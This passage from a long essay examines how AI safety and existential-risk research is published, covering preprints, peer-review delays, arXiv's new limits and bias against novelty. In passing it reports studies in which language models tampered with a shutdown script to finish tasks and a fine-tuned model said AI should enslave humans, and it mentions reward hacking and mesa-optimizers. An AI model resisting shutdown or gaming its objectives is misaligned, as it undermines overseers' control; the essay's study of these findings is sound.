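Charles Jones of Stanford, a leading theorist of economic growth, published "The A.I. Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk" in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024. He frames the dilemma as a question economists know how to answer: how long should society keep using AI if it raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year?

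In the simplest version, another year is worthwhile if the growth rate exceeds the risk multiplied by the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones starts that value at six. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose. At these rates, society should stop when the value reaches ten.

The answer then depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption, society should continue for 40 years. People end up about 55 times richer if they survive, but they have about a one-in-three chance of dying. If extra consumption loses its appeal somewhat faster, society should stop after four and a half years, having run a risk of about 4%. An economist can dispute the inputs without first accepting any theory about how AI would kill people.

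Jones was already a prominent economist who chose to work on the subject, so the paper itself looks like evidence that economics was taking it up. But Jones also had ties to GPI, having given its annual economics lecture in 2020–21, and is marked as a research affiliate on its final list. GPI's salaried economists wrote none of the list's other articles in the most prestigious general journals. Affiliates with posts elsewhere wrote the ones in *Econometrica* and the *American Economic Review*, and an outside contributor to GPI's working paper series wrote the one in the *Journal of Political Economy*. In economics, GPI seems to have reached the top journals mainly by interesting people who already published there. That may well have been the cheapest approach, but it makes GPI's own contribution hard to measure.

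### Two preprints in machine learning

In 2016 six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, including Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, posted "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They themselves restated concerns about superintelligence as machine-learning problems, using examples such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because nobody told it not to. They described five problems: harmful side effects, gaming the measure of success ("reward hacking"), supervising systems whose work takes a lot of time or money to check, exploring safely while learning, and coping with conditions unlike those in training.

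Three years later Evan Hubinger and four co-authors released "Risks from Learned Optimization" as a preprint and as a series of posts on the Alignment Forum. They worried that training could produce a model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. They called such a model a mesa-optimizer. Its goal might match the intended one during training but differ from it afterwards.

Neither paper seems to have gone through peer review since. The first has thousands of citations on Google Scholar and the second has hundreds, but a better sign of influence is how other researchers divide up the field. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched three databases for work in 11 areas of AI safety, ethics and policy. Three of those areas (reward hacking, safe exploration and changed conditions) come from the list of five problems. They collected their data in January 2020, about seven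 months after the preprint by Hubinger and his co-authors. They already called the mesa-optimizer an important concept for long-term research, though nobody had yet shown that it mattered in practice.

Peer review came later. In 2022 ICML accepted a paper by Lauro Langosco, David Krueger and others reporting experiments in which game-playing agents kept their skills in new surroundings but pursued the wrong goal. The experiments tested a problem closely related to the 2019 worry, under the plainer name of goal misgeneralisation. Conference reviewers could check such experiments much more easily than the long conceptual argument behind them.

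Skipping review has drawbacks even in machine learning. Juric and colleagues noted that much interesting work on AI safety appeared only in preprints, blogs and blog comments. They thought this made ideas harder to share and more likely to be reinvented. The two preprints avoided these problems, but they became famous because they did, so they may not be typical.

### Who works with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) report the largest study of AI safety's links with a neighbouring field. They asked whether AI safety researchers write papers with AI ethics researchers, who concentrate on present harms such as bias.

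Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for candidates using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and just 609 matched both. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

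By Roytburg and Miller's measure, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either the safety or the ethics community. Five steps from co-author to co-author connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the community labels at random. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two communities, so they conclude that contact depends on a few brokers.

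That last result is evidence of a real but only moderate separation. The figure was still 52.9% when the labels were shuffled, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network, in which a few people have a great many co-authors. Just over half the authors on the map had also matched keywords from both sides, so the divide can't be as absolute as the headline number implies.

The study doesn't show whether safety researchers read work on ethics, since people can learn from each other's papers without writing one together. It also leaves out philosophy and economics journals, where GPI published its work. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints, partly because these hadn't passed peer review. Yet they cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as a preprint and credit it with defining the field's technical agenda. They also drew their safety keywords from surveys built around its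 five problems.

### Krueger and Byrnes on reaching specialists

In 2023 Krueger, a machine-learning professor, described on LessWrong his conversations with AI safety researchers outside universities. He had urged them to write their work up properly and submit it to machine-learning conferences. They answered that this was a lot of work, and that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. Krueger replied that they were forgetting the people they didn't know, some of whom had valuable expertise, and that ordinary machine-learning researchers were becoming interested in safety. They partly agreed, but said they had neither the skill nor the time. Krueger concluded that funders should make funding conditional on work that outsiders could read.

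Krueger also suggested, more cynically, that researchers who don't publish formally protect themselves from competition, since anyone interested has to come and talk to them and nobody more experienced shows that the work is wrong. Several readers found this implausible, because anybody can open a forum post. They thought researchers judged formal publication not worth the effort or found academic writing tedious. But Krueger's main point doesn't depend on the motive. A post can be open to all and still use so much private vocabulary that a specialist gives up. One commenter had shown forum articles to people in machine learning, who said they had never heard of the author or couldn't tell what the claim was supposed to mean.

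Steven Byrnes, who uses neuroscience to study AI safety, gave the fullest reply. In two years of full-time work on alignment, he had published no peer-reviewed paper on the subject. Instead he wrote some posts for neuroscientists that didn't assume knowledge of AI safety jargon. He emailed researchers whose work he discussed to ask for comments before posting, and wrote to others with questions about their papers. Some authors told him he might be the first person, apart from referees and close collaborators, to have read their paper in detail. He was confident that far more neuroscientists knew his ideas than would have if he had spent the same time on journal articles.

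Byrnes thought that, for some projects, preparing a conference paper would cut the time left for research and for explaining it to colleagues by half or more. Anyone who wanted the format of an academic paper could post a preprint with much less effort. He accepted that somebody had to communicate with machine-learning researchers, but expected academics such as Krueger to keep doing it anyway.

Byrnes gives an impression rather than a count, and his method takes unusual energy. A commenter who writes for both journals and forums pointed out that most people won't approach strangers as he does, and that a beginner without a doctorate may get no answer. Emails also reach only specialists the sender has already identified. Benavoli and colleagues are a good example of the readers Krueger had in mind, since the definitions and proofs in Thornley's work allowed them to work on his problem, but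 a preprint would have given them the same material. If writing for outsiders matters most, Krueger and Byrnes disagree less than they appear to. Several people in the discussion recommended a carefully written preprint as the compromise, although arXiv's moderators sometimes reject papers that still look like blog posts.

### What else could explain the uptake

None of these cases shows how much publishing in a journal adds. GPI had raised £5.5 million by late 2019, £2.5 million of it from Open Philanthropy, and spent some of its money on bringing academics to Oxford. A philosopher who wrote about longtermism after a GPI workshop may have done so because of an article in a good journal, or because the workshop was interesting and the people there were friendly. The journal articles may also have persuaded the philosopher to accept the invitation, in which case publication and outreach were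 both necessary and citation counts could not divide the credit between them.

AI also became much more important while GPI was publishing. Jones's paper came out when economists generally were starting to write about AI. Thornley's came out in 2024, and the next year Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues reported that several leading language models had interfered with a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems. Benavoli and colleagues describe that experiment in their introduction, and Thorstad spends more than a page on it, partly to argue that clearer instructions removed much of the effect. They might all have written about shutdown even without Thornley's paper.

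The preprints don't prove that journals are unnecessary either. Researchers at Google and OpenAI helped write them, people in the field already read preprints, and nobody has compared these preprints with the many on AI safety that went unnoticed.

A fairer test would follow papers of similar quality that journals or conferences narrowly accepted or narrowly rejected, and see which ones outsiders later used. NeurIPS has enough borderline papers for this. Philosophers working on existential risk would probably have to wait a long time for a sample, since GPI had only two acceptances in 2020–21.

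## How much time publication takes

People who call publication slow may mean that readers have to wait to see a work, that readers can see it but have to wait for anyone to certify it, or that authors spend hours on formatting and revisions instead of new research. Posting a preprint nearly eliminates the wait to see a work, but it doesn't speed up certification or save authors much effort.

Research can circulate months before peer review certifies it, as a paper on AI misbehaviour shows. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues posted a preprint about training GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The trained model gave harmful answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, saying, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment". Willison (2025) quoted the preprint on a blog on 25 February. Certification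 came about five months later, when the researchers presented *Emergent Misalignment* at ICML, and again in January 2026 in *Nature*. Before *Nature* published an expanded version, the researchers answered two rounds of referees' reports and rewrote every section.

Few people count the hours they spend on publication. LeBlanc and colleagues surveyed 372 researchers for *Scientific sinkhole* (2019) and found that a typical manuscript took 14 hours to format and needed two attempts before a journal accepted it. The respondents were estimating from memory, and the 14 hours exclude harder work, such as new experiments for a referee, which can take weeks. A young academic who needs the article to get a job may find this worthwhile, but an independent researcher with a secure grant gains much less from the same work.

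### Review times by field

*The publishing delay in scholarly peer-reviewed journals* (Björk and Solomon, 2013) measured the time from submission to publication at 135 journals. Business and economics journals took the longest, at about 18 months, twice as long as chemistry journals.

The most prestigious economics journals have been slower still. *The Slowdown of the Economics Publishing Process* (Ellison 2002) found that *Econometrica* took about nine months to accept a paper in 1970 and about 26 months in 1999. Much of the increase came from editors asking for more extensive revisions. These figures are old, and some journals have since tried to speed up. *Publishing Economics* (Hadavand, Hamermesh and Wilson 2024) attributes much of the delay, especially in the slowest cases, to authors who take a long time to revise.

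The evidence for philosophy is weaker. Björk and Solomon put the arts and humanities among the slower fields, but that category covers much more than philosophy. The American Philosophical Association has collected reports from authors about how long individual journals took, but authors who waited a long time for a rejection are probably more likely to file a report than those who were rejected quickly.

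Machine-learning conferences work to fixed dates and are faster than journals. In 2025, the NeurIPS deadline for full papers was 15 May, and decisions came 18 weeks later, on 18 September. *Nature* received the emergent-misalignment paper, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), on 18 April 2025. It accepted the paper seven months later, on 19 November, and published it online after another eight weeks.

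All these figures start from submission to the journal or conference that eventually accepts the paper. If two other journals rejected it first, the author may have waited a year longer than the official dates show. A conference rejection usually adds several months too, because the author has to wait for the next suitable deadline.

### From first draft to publication

The time between a work's first public version and its formal publication includes those earlier rejections, but also any time the author spent on other things. The table gives this time for six works on existential risk or closely related questions. The only one not mentioned earlier is *In defense of fanaticism*, a philosophy paper about whether a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can be better than a certain modest one. It was first released as a GPI working paper (Wilkinson, 2020) and later published in the journal *Ethics*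 (Wilkinson, 2022).

| Work | First public version | Formal publication | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greaves and MacAskill, "The Case for Strong Longtermism" | 2019, GPI working paper | September 2025, Oxford University Press volume | About 6 years |
| Wilkinson, "In Defense of Fanaticism" | September 2020, GPI working paper | January 2022, *Ethics* | 16 months |
| Langosco, Krueger and others on goal misgeneralisation | May 2021, preprint | July 2022, ICML | 14 months |
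| Jones, "The A.I. Dilemma" | November 2023, economics working paper | December 2024, *American Economic Review: Insights* | 13 months |
| METR's time-horizon study | March 2025, post and preprint | December 2025, NeurIPS | Almost 9 months |
| Betley and colleagues, emergent misalignment | February 2025, preprint | July 2025, ICML; January 2026, *Nature* | 5 months; almost 11 months |

The six works in the table are all well known and were all eventually published. The table leaves out papers that authors abandoned after several rejections or never submitted, so it can't establish a typical delay for the field. It does show that even successful papers often circulate for a year or more before passing peer review.

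The longest delay, that of Greaves and MacAskill's "The Case for Strong Longtermism", probably has little to do with referees. The paper came out in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a 608-page collection, and chapters in a collection normally have to wait for one another. Schmidt and Barrett asked readers to cite their chapter, "Longtermist Political Philosophy", as a 2023 publication, and "Minimal and Expansive Longtermism", by Greaves and Tarsney, gave the same year for Greaves and MacAskill's. The contributors evidently expected the book to appear about two years earlier than it did.

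Greaves and MacAskill had also made significant revisions to the paper, including new definitions of the thesis itself, which the Global Priorities Institute (2021) announced in *New Global Priorities Institute working papers*. A critic of the 2019 text might therefore have attacked a definition that Greaves and MacAskill later dropped. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) was still a working paper, so for years philosophers discussing the most prominent argument for longtermism had to respond to a text that could still change.

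A short gap between preprint and acceptance can also be misleading. *Philosophical Studies* accepted Thornley's paper on the shutdown problem a month after he posted the preprint. Journals rarely review a philosophy paper that fast, so he had probably submitted it well before he posted it, in which case the review took longer than the gap suggests.

### What goes out of date during review

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often their work is at least as good as the human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the benchmark in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that a new model had scored 41.3%, more than sixteen times the best score just over a year earlier.

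If Mazeika and colleagues had kept their paper private and sent it to an economics journal, and publication had taken the average 18 months, it would appear in April 2027, reporting that AI agents fail at almost all freelance work. An official who relied on that finding to plan for unemployment would be badly wrong, even though every number in the paper was correct when it was written. Four months of conference review would have been less harmful, but the paper would still have described the best agent of the previous autumn.

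Some parts of the paper go out of date faster than others. The choice of projects and the grading method matter just as much after the scores change, and the 41.3% would mean little without the earlier 2.5% for comparison. If a referee had found that the graders were too generous, that criticism would still be useful in 2027. So it makes sense to publish the measurement quickly and review the method more slowly.

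Wilkinson's argument about gambles on tiny probabilities goes out of date much more slowly, because it only sets out what someone who rejects such gambles must also accept. Thorstad's calculation of the value of reducing extinction risk also dates slowly, although new evidence could change the risk figures people use in it. Delay can still do harm in philosophy, because donors and researchers may act on a mistaken argument while its critics wait for a journal to publish their replies.

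### What a preprint can't speed up

Posting the emergent-misalignment paper in February 2025 let other groups build on it while *Nature* was still reviewing it. They found the same effect in models they trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and other narrow material. When a referee asked whether insecure code was a special case, Betley and colleagues could cite these results in their reply.

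*Nature*'s *Peer Review File* shows that the referees disagreed about how much the follow-up research counted. One treated the amount of it as a sign that the paper was important. Another repeatedly pointed out that it had not passed peer review, and complained that its results were not in the paper itself. The other groups' preprints had become available within days, but this second referee did not find them persuasive without peer review.

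The preprint also limited what the referees could change. The sceptical referee thought "emergent" was hype and a misuse of a term from the study of complex systems, and asked for another name. Betley and colleagues first answered that a change would be impractical because several later papers already used the term. After the referee complained again, they made the better argument that language-model researchers use "emergent" for abilities found only in larger models. *Nature* printed the name with an explanation. Keeping the paper private until acceptance would have given the referee a better chance of changing the name, but the other groups would have started months later.

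### arXiv's limits on submissions

Preprints are quick only if a server accepts them quickly. arXiv doesn't review papers for correctness, but volunteer moderators check that each is a suitable piece of research, and they now have far more to check. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and attributes part of the growth to AI tools that make papers faster to produce.

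arXiv's first major restriction came on 31 October 2025. *Attention Authors*, an arXiv announcement from that day, says that review articles and position papers in computer science must pass peer review and be accepted by a journal or conference before authors submit them to arXiv. (A review article surveys other people's research, and a position paper argues for a view.) Moderators had previously accepted such papers at their discretion, according to HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*. The rule doesn't cover ordinary research papers, a point on which 404 Media had to correct its own report.

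This matters more for existential-risk research than for most computer science, because so much of the field consists of arguments about systems that don't exist yet. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mostly described problems and proposed experiments, so it might well have counted as a position paper. Under the present rule, it could then have had to wait for a conference to accept it before it was posted on arXiv. Workshop review would probably not have been enough, since arXiv generally doesn't accept it for this purpose.

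Readers on arXiv now can't see these papers until they are certified. Authors can still post them on a personal website or a forum, and the Stanford Digital Repository offered to host affected papers by Stanford authors. But machine-learning researchers are less likely to come across a paper in these places, and an independent organization has no university repository to use.

Since January 2026, first-time submitters have also needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field (Library Learning Space, 2026). An email address from a university or similar institution used to be enough. The change mainly affects newcomers at universities, because independent researchers usually had no such address.

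The broadest restriction took effect on 1 October 2026 and applies to every subject. Each person may make at most two new submissions per calendar month and have at most three active at once. Rejected papers count towards the total, according to Avasthi (2026), who objects that the supply of volunteers now determines how much science can enter the record.

The cap applies only to the person who submits the paper, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) noted. A large team can therefore divide its submissions among its members. Few existential-risk researchers finish more than two papers a month anyway. The cap is most likely to affect someone who works alone with AI tools, or a small organization where one person submits everything.

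Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that low-quality submissions can delay good papers "for days or weeks". More researchers will notice these delays, but posting on arXiv is still much faster than publishing in a journal.

Both the 2025 rule and the cap were still in force in late 2026, though Boboris described the cap as a stopgap while arXiv improves its procedures. Submissions have not yet fallen, and arXiv received a record 42,152 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was about 4% more than in September, while doubling every two years would mean growth of roughly 3% a month. Submissions might have risen even faster without the cap, so one month's total is weak evidence about its effect.

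### What authors get for the wait

Defenders of slow review say that it improves papers. The emergent-misalignment paper supports them up to a point. The researchers had trained a model on number sequences with sinister associations, such as 666, and a referee wanted this experiment moved to an appendix unless they added controls. They trained further models on ordinary numbers, and those models showed almost no misalignment, which makes it much more likely that the sinister numbers caused the misalignment. The same referee asked about the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, and the researchers found misalignment at every other value they tested.

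Betley and colleagues told the referees that their feedback had significantly strengthened the paper. The new controls are evidence that it did, although authors have every reason to say this to people who can still recommend rejection. Some of the other improvements came from readers of the preprint, such as the results on medical and financial advice, which were other groups' work. In *The Evolution of Preprints*, telescoper reports that comments from arXiv readers have often been far more useful than a journal reviewer's, and have sometimes exposed a basic flaw that a referee missed.

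Larger comparisons find that most papers change less than this one did. *Comparing published scientific journal articles to their pre-print versions* (Klein et al., 2019) used software to compare the text of papers on arXiv and a biology preprint server with the journal versions, and found very little difference. *Comparing quality of reporting between preprints and peer-reviewed articles in the biomedical literature* (Carneiro et al., 2020) checked whether papers gave the details a reader needs to judge them. The journal versions included about five percentage points more of those details than their preprints.

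*Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley et al., 2022) compared the abstracts of about 180 preprints from early 2020 with their published versions. The conclusions had changed noticeably in 17% of the abstracts about COVID-19 and 7% of the others, but most of these changes left the main finding intact.

These studies may understate the effect of peer review. Some authors post a preprint only after one journal's referees have corrected it, and a crucial control may add just a few lines to a long paper. METR's addition of the word "Software" to its title was an important correction, but it would hardly register in a comparison of texts. The studies also cover mainly physics, mathematics and biomedicine, so they provide little evidence about how review affects philosophical arguments, where a referee's objection can force the author to give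 up a premise.

Even so, a typical paper seems to gain modestly from many months of review. Hadavand and colleagues found that papers at the top economics journals later received more citations if they went through an extra round of revision. Papers that the journal held for longer did not, and those whose authors took longer over revisions received fewer. Editors may ask for another round mainly when a paper is promising, so the revisions may not have caused the extra citations. But the results give no sign that a manuscript improves while waiting for a referee, which is why some newer outlets pay referees to be quick.

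## How publication affects the choice of questions

Slow review delays finished work, but the prospect of review can also stop researchers from starting some work at all. A philosopher who expects referees to dislike a question can choose another before writing anything, and journals will have no record of the dropped question. Researchers outside universities avoid much of this pressure, though their funders and readers also have preferences.

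### What authors change before they submit

Most journals serve one discipline. Whether civilisation could recover from a nuclear war depends on climate, farming, trade and politics, but an economics journal will probably publish only the part that looks like economics. A researcher can narrow the question, split it into several papers or give up on it. Thornley split the shutdown problem between philosophers and machine-learning researchers, but many questions are harder to split.

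Length limits also favour narrow questions. NeurIPS allows nine pages of main text, and its reviewers don't have to read the appendices. Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI has six steps, and nine pages are enough to defend one of them properly. Somebody then has to combine the steps, and conferences give little credit for a synthesis with no new result.

Reviewers also want novelty. *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers* (2026) describes novelty as a particularly prominent criterion, especially at high-impact journals, and warns that reviewers may miss a contribution if authors promote it too little. Authors therefore have a reason to advertise what is new and to avoid work that is useful but not new, such as rechecking a calculation that governments already rely on.

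Failed attempts are the work least likely to be published. In a 2014 paper in *Science*, Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits followed 221 social-science experiments from a single American programme, including those that never became papers. Experiments with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than those with null results, and 60 points more likely to be written up. Most of the null results that went unpublished were dropped before peer review. On a forum, a researcher can describe a failed approach to AI safety in an afternoon and perhaps save someone else months of work, though nobody knows how many researchers do this.

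### Whether journals turn away novel work

In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) examined the reference lists of 661,643 papers published in 2001. They counted a paper as novel if it cited two journals that no paper since 1980 had cited together, and gave it a higher score the less those journals had in common. One high-scoring paper, which explained how an epilepsy drug works, cited *Gene Expression* alongside the *Journal of Clinical Psychiatry*. It prompted many studies of the drug as a cancer treatment. Only 11% of papers made any new pairing. They compared the highest-scoring 1% in each field, which they called highly novel, with papers that made no new pairing.

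| Outcome for highly novel papers | Difference from papers with no new pairing |
|---|---|
| Odds of reaching the most-cited 1% within 15 years | 57% higher |
| Odds of falling in the least-cited tenth, not the middle 80% | 15% higher |
| Odds of reaching the 1% most cited by other fields | 95% higher |
| Odds of reaching the 1% most cited by their own field | No significant difference |
| Impact factor of the journal (its recent citations per article) | 17% lower |

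Highly novel papers were also slow to gather citations. For the first few years, they were less likely than ordinary papers to be among the most cited, and in their own field this disadvantage lasted seven years. A young academic may face a hiring committee well before then. Novel papers may also take longer to review. A study of about 700,000 publications linked novelty to a longer wait between submission and acceptance (summarised by its authors in *Higher Novelty, Longer Handling Process*, Information Matters, 2022).

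The journal result is the least certain in the table. Before Wang and colleagues adjusted for differences such as field and number of authors, novel papers appeared on average in journals with *higher* impact factors. The score also may not measure novelty. Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues (2019) tested it in *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?*, using biomedical papers that experts had tagged with labels such as "new finding". The score mostly failed to match the tags. An older score, based on how rare a pairing is rather than whether it is completely new, matched them better.

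*Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) posed a bigger challenge because its data included rejected manuscripts. It applied a version of the older score to manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. The journals accepted the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth; the average acceptance rate was 32%. At *Cell*, a leading biology journal, editors favoured novel papers by 18 points even among papers that referees had liked equally.

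But at the same journals, conventionality helped papers even more than novelty did. The most conventional fifth had a 19.9-point advantage over the least conventional, although *Cell* was an exception. A paper can score high on both measures if most of its references are ordinary and a few are unusual. Papers that cited an unusually wide range of journals did worse. The safest way to publish a strange idea is apparently to put it in an otherwise normal paper, which is roughly what Thornley did with decision theory and Jones with growth economics. A broad synthesis of five disciplines can't use this approach.

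The two studies can both be right. If researchers expect novel papers to have trouble at prestigious journals and submit them to less prestigious ones, the papers will end up there even though editors at the prestigious journals would have welcomed them. Neither study could count researchers who gave up on a novel idea. Teplitskiy and colleagues were also missing about half of the papers that *Cell* had rejected, and they had no data from philosophy or economics.

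Grant reviewers do seem to dislike novelty. In *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), experts scoring medical research proposals at a leading university gave lower scores to highly novel ones. Teplitskiy and colleagues suggest that sensible reviewers initially doubt surprising ideas, and that applicants, unlike researchers submitting finished papers, have no results yet to persuade them. If so, existential-risk research is at a disadvantage, because even a finished paper forecasting an unprecedented catastrophe can't supply the result a doubtful referee would want.

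### Armstrong and anthropic decision theory

Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician at FHI, had worked on how to reason about one's own place among many observers. This matters for existential risk because of the Doomsday argument, which infers from our position in the order of human births that extinction is probably near.

In the standard puzzle, called Sleeping Beauty, experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. Philosophers disagree about whether, on waking, she should think the chance of heads is a half or a third. Armstrong (2011) asked instead what she should do. Suppose that each time she wakes she can pay *x* pounds for a ticket worth £1 if the coin landed tails. If she cares about her total winnings, always buying gives her −*x* after heads and 2(1 − *x*) after tails, so she should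 pay up to about 67p. If she cares about the average per waking, she should pay only up to 50p. The most she should pay therefore depends on her goals, and she can work it out without choosing between a half and a third.

In the LessWrong discussion *The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory*, a reader asked whether people should behave as if extinction were more likely. Armstrong answered that someone who wants to raise average welfare should, but someone who wants to raise total welfare should not.

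In the same discussion he described trying to publish the work. He had sent it to *Philosophical Quarterly*, *Philosophical Review*, *Mind*, *Synthese*, *Erkenntnis*, the *Journal of Philosophy* and the *Harvard Review of Philosophy*. Some journals rejected it outright, and others rejected it after he had made the revisions they asked for. Some referees thought it unimportant or were committed to the question about probability. Those who found it badly explained disagreed about which parts.

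Armstrong blamed his paper's rejections on academics' habit of keeping to their own specialties. Philosophers were working on anthropic probability, and he was telling them that it was the wrong question. He also admitted that the paper didn't cite the work on probability and decisions that might have supported this claim from first principles. A referee could fairly have asked for those citations, so the rejections weren't necessarily mistakes.

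*Anthropic Decision Theory* appeared anyway, as a preprint and as an FHI technical report. arXiv lists it under physics, in data analysis, with cross-listings in AI and popular physics, which suggests it was hard to place. One reader in the discussion still recommended it as the best short explanation of the subject. Armstrong lost the time he spent on rewriting and a way to reach philosophers. He had hoped to "lure" them to updateless decision theory, a more general approach that Wei Dai had proposed on LessWrong, but he dropped that plan when the paper failed.

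Dai answered with a story about a different paper. As an intern at an industry laboratory, he found a fairly simple improvement to a widely used cryptographic tool and spent a month or two writing it up with a former professor's help. A top conference rejected it. The comments were too short to show him how to improve it, and he thought none of the reviewers had understood the main idea. His mentor was unsurprised and wanted to discuss where to send it next, but Dai gave up on academic publishing. He lost little, since he could post his ideas to mailing lists, but other referees never got a chance to correct the first reviewers' judgment. Another participant had found academia more pleasant, and thought that studying what journals wanted was hard work but made papers stronger.

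### MIRI and "Logical Induction"

Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it believes, so it can't assign useful odds to a digit of pi that nobody has calculated. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI proposed a solution in "Logical Induction". They treated probabilities as market prices, so a statement with a 30% probability costs 30 cents and pays a dollar if it turns out to be true. The prices are good enough if no trader using a strategy that is reasonably fast to compute can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. They also gave a procedure that meets this standard but is far too slow to use.

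"Logical Induction" grew out of two less impressive results at MIRI. One was a method for making a reasoner respect logical relations, such as one statement ruling out another. The other was a method for making it notice when statements of a certain kind usually turn out to be true. The obvious way to get one ability prevented the other. Open Philanthropy's reviewers read the papers on the separate methods and were unimpressed. MIRI's staff agreed that the proofs were easy (one had taken less than a week) but said the hard part was noticing the conflict, which led to the later paper.

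A referee can judge the difficulty of a proof much more easily than the difficulty of finding the right question, which is a real problem for peer review. But MIRI made this point with hindsight. Other easy papers on odd questions may have led nowhere, and a reviewer in early 2016 had no good way to tell them from papers that would prove useful.

When a critic urged MIRI to publish more in academic venues, a staff member replied that a nonprofit's advantage was its freedom to do work that would neither make a company money nor help an academic publish. The staff member argued that recreating "publish or perish" inside MIRI would give up that freedom, and that the researchers might as well move to a university. MIRI also chose topics that it expected academics to neglect. In decision theory, for example, philosophers mostly discussed which choice seems reasonable to the person making it, while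 MIRI studied how to program a robot that would reliably choose well.

MIRI did not reject journals and conferences altogether. It planned more conference papers, and its operations staff formatted and submitted them so that researchers didn't have to. It considered "Logical Induction" a lucky case because the paper was both useful research and attractive to academics. A short version appeared in the proceedings of a 2017 conference on reasoning about knowledge, but the full paper, which is well over 100 pages long, has circulated mainly as a preprint.

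The work helped MIRI win its larger grant from Open Philanthropy in 2017. But MIRI's freedom also meant that nobody had made its staff explain to outsiders why their questions mattered, and by their own account they explained this poorly when the foundation asked in 2016. The critic said this made MIRI look more like a mystical tradition than a research group.

### Cotra's forecast and Growiec's economics paper

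In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, posted a draft report estimating when AI might transform the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The foundation wanted such a forecast to help decide how much to spend on AI risk. Cotra used biology to guess how much computation it would take to train an AI that could do this. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ by the age of 32. At the other extreme, all the nervous systems in evolutionary history may have performed about 10⁴¹. Cotra weighted these and several intermediate "anchors", then projected how fast computing would get cheaper, how fast algorithms would improve and how much developers would spend. The median forecast was around 2050.

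Cotra's biological anchors report doesn't clearly fit any journal. A neuroscientist could check its estimate of the brain's computing power and an economist its spending figures, but the weights given to the anchors were Cotra's own judgement, and they mattered a great deal because the anchors differed by a factor of 10¹⁷. Cotra doesn't seem to have submitted the report to a journal, and released it as a set of online documents with a request not to spread its charts on social media because the numbers were still changing.

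Skipping journal review let Cotra publish quickly, and the report drew serious criticism. In 2021 Yudkowsky argued at length that the brain's computation is a poor guide to what a machine would need. In 2022 Cotra moved the central estimate for transformative AI earlier, to about 2040, and the next year Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, used the same framework to model the speed of AI progress. A journal might still have been reviewing the original by then. The academic drawback was that outsiders had to cite an unfinished draft, and no editor ever made Cotra defend the weights to a neuroscientist and an economist together.

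The economist Jakub Growiec wrote a paper with Klaus Prettner on economic growth and the chance that AI destroys humanity. Seminar audiences received it well, but Growiec reported in the post *Publishing academic papers on transformative AI is a nightmare* (2025) that journal editors rejected it seven times without review before one sent it to referees. One rejection, from *Futures*, a journal for the interdisciplinary study of the future, stated that the topic "falls outside of the scope of this journal", according to a reading of the post on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2025).

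The subject alone can't explain why seven editors rejected Growiec and Prettner's paper. Jones published on almost the same trade-off in one of the best economics journals, and Growiec had placed an earlier article, *Existential risk from transformative AI*, in a journal published by a university in Vilnius. Jones was well known, and economists could check his model quickly. Growiec and Prettner's paper may also have had weaknesses that its authors would be unlikely to mention, but the editors rejected it without asking referees to look for any.

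In a later comment, Growiec still rated peer review above posting unreviewed working papers, and wanted a new journal that the main citation indexes would list.

### How Oxford's institutes chose their topics

In its first newsletter, in 2006, FHI promised to concentrate on questions that "are amenable to analysis" and where new insights would most help humanity manage its future. Sandberg recalls that the institute looked for neglected topics, showed that progress on them was possible and then tried to hand them over to others.

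The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was not always free to choose its questions. Its first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was a European study of human enhancement, such as drugs that improve memory. FHI produced what the grant required and tried to protect some time for the questions it cared about. Sandberg quotes someone at FHI who described this as having to "chase academic funding pots".

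Around 2010, FHI moved most of its effort away from human enhancement because the subject no longer looked important enough. Academics were still very interested in it, so an institute that wanted easy publications would have stayed. Bostrom had started a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI kept growing until it became *Superintelligence*, published in 2014. A journal article or a grant with fixed deliverables would have given him little room to spend five years developing one chapter.

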